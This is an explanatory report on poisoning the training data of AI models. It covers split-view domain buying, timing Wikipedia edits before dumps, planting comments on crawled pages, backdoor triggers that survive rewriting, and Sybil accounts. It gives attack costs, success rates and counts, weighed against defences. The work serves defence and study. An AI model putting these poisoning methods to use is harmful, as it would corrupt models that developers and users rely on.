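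The second attack targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to recognise sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and substituted each for 1,000 images whose entries LAION had marked as unsafe. The filter then wrongly flagged at least nine of the ten. (The paper gives the success rate as 90% in one place and "above 90%" in another.)

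The 60% and 90% figures are rough because they come from small samples in a single training run. They still show that an attacker who can't change the captions can choose which domains to buy based on the captions of their images. Cost offers little protection, since $1,000 would buy domains hosting about 200,000 of the dataset's images, and each target needed only 1,000 images.

### Looking for real attacks

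To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one among the CC3M domains with more than ten images. A domain speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement.

LAION-400M was harder to check. By August 2022, 183 million of its images, nearly half, had changed at least slightly, across 4.2 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence that there was no large, crude attack, but the sample could easily have missed an attacker who needed only 1,000 images, and the search ended in 2022.

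It would also have missed people who poison their own work. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on the art site ArtStation after the release of Stable Diffusion, in which users didn't need to buy a domain and simply uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" to taint future training data.

### Content hashes

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, the same kind of fingerprint developers use to find exact copies of a text. The download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash doesn't match the published one. An attacker who buys a domain after the maintainer has computed the hashes therefore can't add any poisoned images. However, the hashes can't be used to tell whether the original images were clean.

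Discarding every image that no longer matches its original hash makes the dataset much smaller, because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though nearly all of them had presumably changed for innocent reasons. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them. But researchers have shown that an attacker can craft a different image with the same perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

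After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists began to publish hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

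The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks, including the three released after the first version of their paper. The reviewers were right that integrity checks are a known fix, but given the CC3M figures, developers may still prefer to go without them.

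### Timing an edit

Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live pages and instead offers complete snapshots, known as dumps. Developers value the text highly. Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger corpus. Some developers repeat Wikipedia several times in their training data, so one poisoned article may appear more than once.

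Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. An attacker who knows when a particular article will be copied can make the edit just beforehand, so that it stays in the snapshot even if editors revert it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

When they studied the English Wikipedia, its snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of their identification numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the starting time. The pace hardly changed between runs, so an article copied nine hours into the last run would be copied about nine hours into the next one. In symbols,

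t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

where t₀ is the start of the new run, t′₀ is the start of the previous run, and t′ is the time at which the previous run reached the article.

Wikimedia doesn't publish t′, the time at which an article is copied into the snapshot, but anyone can estimate it from the public timestamps on edits. The article must have been copied between the last edit that got into the snapshot and the first one that didn't. For a single article this gap is often several days, but each program copied its articles in order, so the gaps for neighbouring articles narrow it down. The resulting estimates of t′ were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most predictions for the next run were within about 30 minutes of the actual time.

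The attacker still has to make the edit early enough to be in the snapshot but late enough that editors don't remove it first. To measure how quickly editors revert vandalism, the researchers examined 18 months of existing edit records and identified reversions by their comments. Half of the reverted edits had lasted no more than about five minutes, but 32% had lasted over an hour, and the average was 2.5 hours.

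If the attacker makes each edit at a fixed interval a from the predicted time, the share of edits that get into the snapshot is

A(a) = the average over all articles of (1 − R) × B

where R is the chance that editors revert the edit before the article is copied, and B is 1 if the edit comes before the copying and 0 if it comes after. The researchers assumed the worst for the attacker on both counts. They used the latest possible copying time to calculate R and the earliest possible one for B. The best choice of a gave a share of 0.065, or 6.5%.

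### What 6.5% means

The 6.5% figure is a success rate per edit, but *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites it as the share of English Wikipedia that is "modifiable", and other readers could easily do the same. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit every article within about a day. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably prevent anyone from reaching that share.

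A smaller attack is more realistic. If each edit has a 6.5% chance of being included in a snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles in, which is the number of documents Souly and colleagues used. An account that made that many bad edits in a day would surely be blocked, so the attacker would need many accounts. How many depends on how fast Wikipedia's volunteers notice the edits. Unlike expired domains, edits are free, so the volunteers' attention limits the number of poisoned articles.

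The true success rate may be higher than 6.5%. An attacker can repeat an edit after someone reverts it, or choose articles that few people watch. The edit records also include only changes that somebody reverted, so they leave out falsehoods that nobody noticed, which would get into every snapshot. The 6.5% seems inconsistent with another figure in the paper. About 10% of the reverted edits lasted a full day, so an attacker who ignored the timetable and made every edit a day early should apparently succeed more often than one who timed each edit carefully. The researchers don't reconcile the two figures.

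The same calculation for 35 other languages gave success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. These Wikipedias also matter more to the models that use them, because developers have less other text in those languages. Multilingual BERT, for instance, was trained entirely on Wikipedia. The same warning about bans and speed limits applies to these success rates.

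### Random order and a delay for review

If Wikimedia copied articles in random order, an attacker couldn't predict when a given article would be copied and would have to keep the false text in place for the whole run. Carlini and colleagues calculate that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles, given a 24-hour run and an average of 2.5 hours before an edit is reverted. They assume that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the text back.

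"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a delay as a more thorough defense. Wikimedia would take a snapshot, hold it for a day, and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Other users' edits would be left out, because an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. Extending review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot. If the attacker's success rate also fell to a fifth, from 6.5% to 1.3%, then poisoning 250 articles would take about 19,000 edits. That many edits would be much harder to hide, though a patient attacker could spread them over several snapshots.

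Reviewers remove only the edits they object to. *Small edits, large models* (2026), from the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, traced how edits by a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians influenced language models. The edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's policies and had survived normal review, so a delay of any length would have let them through. They weren't vandalism, but an attacker could be just as careful, adding true but one-sided material or making changes that look harmless to a human reader.

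### Why Common Crawl can't use these defences

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a developer who downloads its archive gets the content the crawler collected. But a page may already have been poisoned by then. A hash would not reveal this, since there is no earlier, trusted copy to compare the page with.

A review period fails on the wider web because nobody checks billions of unrelated pages or has the authority to correct them, whereas Wikipedia has volunteers who watch articles and a record of every change. Collecting pages in random order would also make little difference. It helps on Wikipedia by forcing attackers to keep false text online while others try to remove it, but attackers can leave text on their own websites for years. A sudden change isn't a useful warning sign, because honest owners also rewrite whole pages.

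Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, which is a modest extra cost for someone who already runs dozens of domains. The rule would also discard legitimate pairs that appear on only one site.

### What had changed by 2026

Stanford researchers reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B, the largest LAION dataset, contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It is still a list of links with text, so a developer who downloads the images without checking hashes could still get images planted by someone who bought an expired domain. More of the domains have probably lapsed as the links have aged. Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, showed 4,269 downloads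 of the English part of the cleaned version in one month of 2026. Users now have to share their contact details first, but this doesn't stop anyone from buying a domain on the list.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published. In January 2026, the foundation released a new export system and stopped the mid-month dumps, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. An attacker therefore gets one chance a month instead of two. The attacker can still know the date, because a reply to The Anome in *SQL metadata files problem*, about the database tables that accompany the text, confirms that the remaining run takes place on the 1st.

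The new exports draw on a table of every page's current version, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes as updated daily. The 6.5% estimate no longer applies to these files because the old prediction method relied on programs that worked through the articles at a steady pace. An attacker might find a new pattern in the daily updates, and the table's description mentions no waiting period for review. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives the reasons for the change as guaranteed service levels and the chance to switch off the old system, so security doesn't seem to have been the motive.

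Part of the old system is also still running. The Wikimedia download page marks the old text dumps as deprecated, but a developer wrote on the task tracker that there was no plan to remove "pages-articles", the file with the current text of all articles. Language-model developers would most likely want this file, and Wikimedia has announced no random order or delay for it.

Developers can now screen some edits themselves. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, supplies each article with information about its latest editor and a score for how likely other editors are to revert the latest change. A developer could leave out risky versions or wait for the next one, but relying on the score can easily lead to mistakes. In the service's example, an editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify one cell of a table about the 2024 Olympics, and the scoring model estimated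 a 72% chance of a reversion.

Choosing when to download may be the more useful defense. In its *hugging face dataset*, Wikimedia Enterprise advertises bulk downloads on a schedule the customer chooses. A developer who picks a date and keeps it private removes the attacker's main advantage without waiting for Wikimedia to change anything. False edits could still get in by luck or because nobody had noticed them.

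## Posting comments on other people's websites

Blogs and news sites let visitors leave comments, so an attacker can add text to many web pages without owning them. Because these comments are spread across many sites, they can get around Common Crawl's per-domain limit.

Graf and colleagues estimated how much of this text would reach a training set. They compared the attack to a propaganda campaign run through automated accounts, except that it targets crawlers instead of people. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect and has no access to the developer's data, code or model. To avoid harming users, they used pages from Common Crawl instead of posting on real websites. They replaced existing comments on those pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the steps used to build Dolma 3.

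### From web page to training set

Their method, HalfLife, splits inclusion into three events that must all happen:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that". A page is injectable if an attacker can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after the crawler and the extraction program turn the page into plain text. The last factor is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

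For the first factor, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4% of them. For the second, they inserted questions with answers, 37.5 words long on average, and the extraction program Resiliparse kept 71.9%. The third factor combines three groups of filters:

- 28.8% of the pages passed the rules on blocked addresses, length, symbols and repetition;
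- 40.4% of those passed the tests for English;
- 47.1% of those passed the quality filter.

Together the filters let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%. The whole formula then gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The filtering figures from the comment experiment look plausible beside those for the real corpus. The rules and the language test together kept 11.6% in the experiment. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models trained on Dolma 3, they kept 15.4% of 252.6 billion documents in the real corpus.

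The wording of a comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which the researchers don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had survived, but survival didn't improve significantly. A page carrying one of these comments, which stated that gravity does not exist in Australia, scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. The filter scores the style of a whole page, so a false sentence at the bottom of a decent article hardly affects the score.

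Removing duplicates didn't reduce survival in the experiment either. The Dolma 3 pipeline only looks for passages of at least 500 bytes that recur on different pages. That is roughly 80 English words, twice the length of these comments. When the pipeline finds several near-identical copies of a page, it keeps the most recently crawled one, which favours the copy with the newest comments.

### How many comments an attacker would need

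At a rate of 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training set takes about 186,000 pages drawn at random from the crawl. But most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker can skip them. On pages that have one, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or just under 4%, so an attacker needs only about 6,300 comments to get 250 documents included. An attacker who also avoided pages in other languages might need about 2,600, if the other rates stayed the same.

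The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments totaled 420,000 tokens, an average of 1,680 each, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need 8,400 comments in the training set to match that total, which would mean posting about 213,000. Graf and colleagues didn't try to plant a backdoor with comments, so their results can't show which estimate is closer.

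They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is only 0.067%. This comparison makes the attack look larger than it is. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and an attacker would reach it only by trying every page in the crawl. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) puts that crawl at 2.16 billion pages. Commenting wherever possible would take about 73 million comments and leave about 2.9 million poisoned documents. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks contribute 6.67 million documents. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls, so an attacker who kept going for years could place more, but each poisoned document would still be someone else's page with a few dozen words added.

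The number of comment sections limits how many poisoned documents an attacker can plant this way, but the limit of 2.9 million per crawl is far too high to help a developer.

### Accounts, moderators and return visits

In an appendix, Graf and colleagues count 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429 (22.6%) let people post without an account. If the same proportion applies to the 3.4%, the inclusion probability for an attacker without accounts drops from 0.13% to about 0.03%, and the attacker would need to try about 820,000 random pages to get 250 documents included.

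That correction may be wrong, because the page counts don't match. The main text describes 181,857 pages from 200 archive files, while the appendix reports twice as many pages with comments in only 100 files of the same crawl. Common Crawl divided the crawl into 100,000 files, so 100 of them should hold about 2.16 million pages. On that basis, 17% of pages have comment systems and 3.9% have forms open to anyone. The 3.4% in the main text could therefore already include only open forms, and cutting it by three quarters would then apply that restriction twice. Putting 3.9% into the formula gives 0.15%, the figure in the paper's introduction, though the match may be a coincidence.

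The discrepancy matters much less for an attacker who looks for open forms than for one who tries pages at random, because the figure of 6,300 comments depends only on the other two factors.

Moderation could matter far more. WordPress, the most common publishing software for blogs, runs 85.2% of the comment pages. HostKnox's *How to configure the discussion settings in WordPress* explains that, by default, WordPress holds an unregistered user's first comment until someone approves it. Edublogs' *Controlling Comments Using Discussion Settings* describes the same default for new sites on its school blogging service. Graf and colleagues set up their own WordPress sites, posted comments there without logging in, and confirmed that the text survived extraction. But these test sites weren't run for real readers, and the researchers acknowledge that a crawled page doesn't reveal what spam protection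 runs on the server.

If m is the share of comments that a site actually publishes, then an attacker needs

250 / (0.719 × 0.055 × m)

comments. With one in ten published, that is about 63,000, and with one in a hundred, about 630,000. At an illustrative hundredth of a cent per attempt, even the larger number would cost $63.

The formula also leaves out the chance that the crawler will return to a page. The researchers put their text into pages that Common Crawl had already downloaded, but a real comment can be collected only if the crawler comes back after the attacker posts it. About 64% of the pages in the December crawl had appeared in an earlier one, so return visits are common, but their likelihood depends on the site.

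### Why advertisements don't work

Advertisers also place text on other people's websites, usually through automated auctions in which the site's owner doesn't approve each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Empty placeholders made up 92.9% of the slots. A script fills these when someone opens the page in a browser, but Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts.

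Some AI crawlers run a page's scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages with a program that does the same. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of the advertising units were frames showing content from another site, and a browser keeps the text in such a frame separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. About two thirds was Google's own topic suggestions for unsold slots, and the rest was stray code.

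The study excluded sponsored articles and other advertisements that the publisher chooses or approves. These could reach a training set like any other article, but an attacker would have to persuade a publisher to run each one, so placing many would be difficult.

### Other extraction programs

The 0.13% figure comes from a single pipeline, and other pipelines could give quite different results. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) applied the same filters to text from three extraction programs. Of the pages that survived filtering, 61% did so with only one of the programs. Two developers who apply the same filters to the same crawl can therefore train on largely different pages if they use different extraction programs.

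It is also unclear which extraction program would let in more comments. Dolma 3 uses Resiliparse, while FineWeb, another large open corpus, uses Trafilatura. *WCXB* (2026), a comparison of extraction programs, found that Resiliparse let through 22.8% of the passages it should have dropped, against 6.6% for Trafilatura. But Trafilatura keeps comments by default, so FineWeb doesn't necessarily contain fewer of them.

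Li and colleagues recommend combining the pages that survive with each of the three programs, which yielded up to 71% more tokens without hurting the models' test scores. A comment would then need to get through only one program, so its chance of being included would probably rise.

Graf and colleagues expect the risk to be greater for languages with less text online, as with the smaller Wikipedias. They also point out that developers of open datasets publish their filters, so attackers can test their comments against them.

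### Rewriting as a filter

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds into pages that had already passed the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What the researchers looked for | Survived |
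|---|---|---|
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful request with a trigger and a compliant answer | The answer | 70.0% |
| The same | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A question with a trigger, answered with random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question with a trigger, repeated word for word as the answer | The repetition | 1.0% |

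A rewriting model is likely to drop a meaningless string, so rewriting works well against backdoors that use one as a trigger. If only 6.7% of triggers survive, an attacker needs about 94,000 comments instead of 6,300 to poison 250 documents. An attacker could still post that many, but they would be easier to notice. Rewriting offers little protection against claims made in ordinary language, because a good paraphrase preserves their meaning. A developer who also trained on the original pages would lose the protection against triggers.

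### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues used plain claims for their training experiments because these survive rewriting best. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring the first company, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

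They tested each model by comparing the probability it gave an answer favouring the first company with the probability it gave the same answer with the company names swapped. Before fine-tuning, unpoisoned models preferred the attacker's choice 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate in the base models and after fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples.

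| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

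The base models clearly picked up the preference. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the effect grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2. Larger models also trained on more text, so the same rate meant more poisoned tokens, which may explain much of the difference. That rate came to about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model, or roughly 500 comments of 50 tokens each, and 520,000 tokens for the largest, or more than 10,000 comments.

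An attacker would have to post a large number of comments. At the measured survival rates, getting 10,000 comments into the training set would require posting about 260,000. For the largest model, the highest poisoning rate, 0.1%, would require about a million comments in the training set, which means posting about 26 million.

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, particularly in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest less than 15%. The largest model's remaining shift was two or three points, which is hard to tell from noise with 20 test questions per pair. The public mostly uses fine-tuned models, so these results are more reassuring for developers than the base results. But *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the 2024 source of Graf and colleagues' three pairs, found that harmful behaviour planted with 0.1% of the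 pretraining data could persist through later alignment training. The largest model here is also small by current standards, and the table is not a firm basis for predicting how fine-tuning would affect a much bigger one.

Most of these results come from poison written as a transcript between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. The researchers repeated the 0.1% test with plain "Q" and "A" labels, and again with no labels. The base models shifted by about as much, 17 to 20 points. After fine-tuning, the largest model kept 2.2 points of the shift from text with the short labels and none of the shift from unlabelled text, which looks most like an ordinary comment.

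### Proposed remedies

Website owners could require accounts, limit how often people post, and use moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. Since WordPress runs most of the affected pages, a change to its software could protect many sites at once. But a developer who collects the pages can't make their owners do any of this.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers use comment-aware extraction, in which the program either removes comments or filters them separately from the article. If the program recognises a comment section and removes it, the inclusion probability there is zero, however many comments an attacker posts. Existing software already offers part of this. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists a setting for treating comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura's *Core functions* includes one for extracting comments, which developers can switch off.

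Recognising comment sections is the harder part. *No comments* (2021) describes an early method in which a person inspects a site's code, finds the markers around its comments and enters them in a file. A few patterns for WordPress might cover a large share of the web, but site designs vary, and an attacker could look for sites that the patterns miss.

Developers also want some of the text that visitors post, because on a forum those posts are the main content and a page without them isn't worth keeping. *AICC* (2025) presents a newer extraction program that scores 0.77 on forums and question-and-answer pages, compared with 0.53 for Resiliparse, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct text.

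Graf and colleagues also propose giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. This would be simple to apply, but it would penalise good articles for the way their sites handle comments. Lastly, they suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as a higher risk. Ordinary readers also add comments between crawls, so this check would flag many harmless pages. The check also needs an earlier copy of the page, and 36% of the pages in the December 2025 crawl were new to Common Crawl.

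## One person posing as many contributors

Graf and colleagues suggested that website owners require an account before anyone can comment. Developers could also limit how much data each account contributes, which would keep any one person's share of the training set small as long as most accounts belong to honest people. In a Sybil attack, one person gets around this limit by running many of the accounts.

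### Why accounts are a poor count of people

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) explained why these attacks are so hard to prevent. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several computers in case one breaks or its owner cheats, but the copies offer no protection if they are all on one computer posing as several.

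Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from identities, the names they present. A dishonest entity may present many identities instead of one. Anyone deciding whether to accept an identity can rely on a trusted authority, their own tests, or the word of others. Douceur shows that without a trusted authority, tests and the word of others aren't enough.

Two strangers can prove that they are two only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. A tester might send each of them a different puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute, and give both of them one minute. This can fail in two ways:

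1. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can solve ρ puzzles in the time allowed, and so present ρ identities.
2. If the tester accepts newcomers at different times, the attacker can solve one puzzle and then use the same computer for the next. Even a single ordinary computer can then present any number of identities.

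Participants might also accept an identity once q accepted identities have vouched for it. That creates two more problems:

3. An attacker who has obtained q identities, through accomplices or computing power, can have them vouch for any number of new ones.
4. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can present one identity to the first q of them, another to the next q, and so on. Each group then vouches for the identity it tested. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

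To rule all this out, everyone would need nearly equal resources, the whole system would have to test all identities at the same time, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

Of these problems, the most important for training data is that one person can use the same phone and software to pass a website's registration test repeatedly. Websites accept new accounts all year, so that person can register again a minute later. Testing everyone at once would solve this, but no website could ask all its users to log in during the same minute.

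Unlike peer-to-peer networks, websites have a central operator who can refuse accounts. But the operator rarely knows who is behind an account, and has to rely on a phone company, a bank or a government to find out. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but points out that Douceur doesn't say how to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people manually or in person, which is expensive on a large scale. Douceur's argument concerns only complete prevention, so an operator can still make extra identities expensive.

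A safety limit based on the share of malicious accounts offers less protection when one person can run many accounts. Suppose a training method works as long as no more than 10% of accounts are malicious. If each malicious person runs g accounts, the method works only if no more than about 10%/g of people are malicious, or 0.1% when g is 100. On a site with 50,000 honest users who have one account each, one person with 5,600 accounts would exceed the 10% limit.

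### What 1,000 contributors would cost

Most online platforms make new users enter a code sent to their phone, according to the study *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, December 2025). Sellers get around this by using large banks of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers to receive the codes for their customers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes the study's price index, which covers more than 500 platforms.

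The table uses average prices from July 2024 to July 2025. The researchers also tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, and succeeded over 90% of the time with one large provider but 21% of the time with another. The last two columns are based on the assumptions that these rates hold in every country and that the buyer also pays for failed attempts.

| Country | Price per verification | 1,000 accounts if all attempts work | If 90% work | If 21% work |
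|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | $89 | $381 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | $111 | $476 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | $289 | $1,238 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | $3,600 | $15,429 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | $5,478 | $23,476 |

The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial". That is fair for the United States and Britain, but less so for Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. Such rules raise the price, but they help a platform much less if it accepts phone numbers from everywhere, because an attacker can buy numbers from a country where they are cheap. The Russian price is out of date, since sellers stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025 after a change in the law.

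Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Each platform checks phone numbers separately, so a seller can reuse one SIM card across hundreds of platforms. This is an example of Douceur's second problem in practice.

After buying verified accounts, the attacker still has to write the posts, disguise the accounts' internet addresses and replace accounts that the platform closes. If each $0.26 account survives for only ten posts, the accounts for 250 posts would cost $6.50. Some sellers also do the posting. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 finding that 200 fake comments on a typical social media post cost about ten euros, or five euro cents each.

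Some services don't check phone numbers. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that people generally don't need a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, so these prices don't limit how many ChatGPT users one person can pose as. OpenAI does require phone verification for an account's first API key, which lets software use its models. But it allows up to three verifications per number, according to *How many times can I use the same phone number*, so verifying 1,000 accounts would take only 334 numbers.

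### Gmail reports and altered malware

When a Gmail user marks a message as "not spam", the click can serve as a labelled training example for the spam filter. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. They wanted the filter to become more lenient by learning from these reports.

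Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts took part, whether Google trained the filter on these reports, or whether the filter got any worse. The campaigns are good evidence that attackers try this on a large scale, but a developer can't work out from them how many accounts an attack takes.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, but notes that limits per account or internet address encourage attackers to get more of both. Bursztein considers such limits a major cause of the black market in accounts and addresses. With a limit of ten reports per account, a spammer with 1,000 accounts could still send 10,000 reports.

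Another case involved VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to scan. Security companies also learn from the uploads. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone used a program to produce many altered versions of a sample from a common ransomware family and uploaded them. Several security companies then began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most wouldn't run.

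The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of the ransomware. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, the files had 74% to 98% similar code and the same compile time, which is when a program turned the source code into a working file. So the samples were easy to trace to one source, whichever accounts had uploaded them. Neither entry gives the number of files or accounts.

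MITRE ATLAS classifies the case as training data poisoning, and some companies may well have retrained their models on the files. The new labels alone don't prove this, because a company could have added a fixed detection rule or copied another company's verdict. How wrong the labels were is also debatable, since the files contained mostly ransomware code.

### Outvoting honest users

The best-documented experiment with fake participants targeted Waze, a navigation app owned by Google that estimates traffic from the speed of its users' phones, and involved no model training. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested whether one attacker could fake a traffic jam. To avoid affecting drivers, they worked at night on remote roads and stopped if a real user came near.

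One simple program could register 1,000 Waze accounts in a day, but a laptop could simulate only ten complete phones at once. The researchers therefore wrote small programs that sent the same messages as the app. One server could run 1,000 of these programs, each posing as a car, with 11% of its memory and 2% of its processing power. The researchers simulated all 1,000 driving slowly along a Texas highway for an hour. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept it on the map until the test ended.

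On an empty road, one slow car was enough. To find out what happens when honest drivers are present, the researchers mixed slow and fast cars in different proportions and worked out a formula that matched the speeds on the map:

S = (S_maj × N_maj + S_avg × N_min) / (N_maj + N_min)

where N_maj and N_min are the number of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_maj is the speed of the larger group, and S_avg is the average speed of all the cars. The formula gives extra weight to the majority. Suppose ten honest drivers travel at 65 miles per hour and an attacker adds fake cars at 15. With nine fake cars, the formula gives 54 miles per hour. With eleven it gives 26, well below the 40 at which Waze marked a highway as congested. Giving the majority extra weight protects honest users while they outnumber the fakes, but two more fake cars turn this protection into an advantage for the attacker.

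Waze calculated these speeds from live reports, so no model learned from the fake cars. The jam would disappear within minutes once reports from normal traffic outweighed the fake ones. False trips could have a more lasting effect if someone later trained a traffic model on Waze's records, but the experiment didn't test this.

Fake profiles in recommender systems affect the trained model. A common kind of recommender predicts what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. An attacker creates profiles with typical ratings for popular films, so that the system matches them with many real users. The attacker then uses each profile to give the highest rating to the film they want to promote.

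The number of fake profiles needed depends heavily on how many honest ratings the film has. If 20 honest users give it an average of three stars, 50 fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.4. If it has 20,000 honest ratings with the same average, the 50 fake ones raise it by only 0.005. An obscure product is therefore much easier to promote than a famous one. At $0.12 each, 50 verified Amazon accounts would cost $6, though Amazon may ignore ratings from accounts that have never bought anything.

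Researchers have studied these attacks since the early 2000s, usually by adding simulated profiles to a public dataset of film ratings and training a recommender on the result. The model does learn from the fake profiles, but the experiments normally leave out the checks a company runs on new accounts. They therefore show how much damage a given number of profiles can do, but provide little evidence of how many an attacker could keep open.

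### Accounts that vouch for one another

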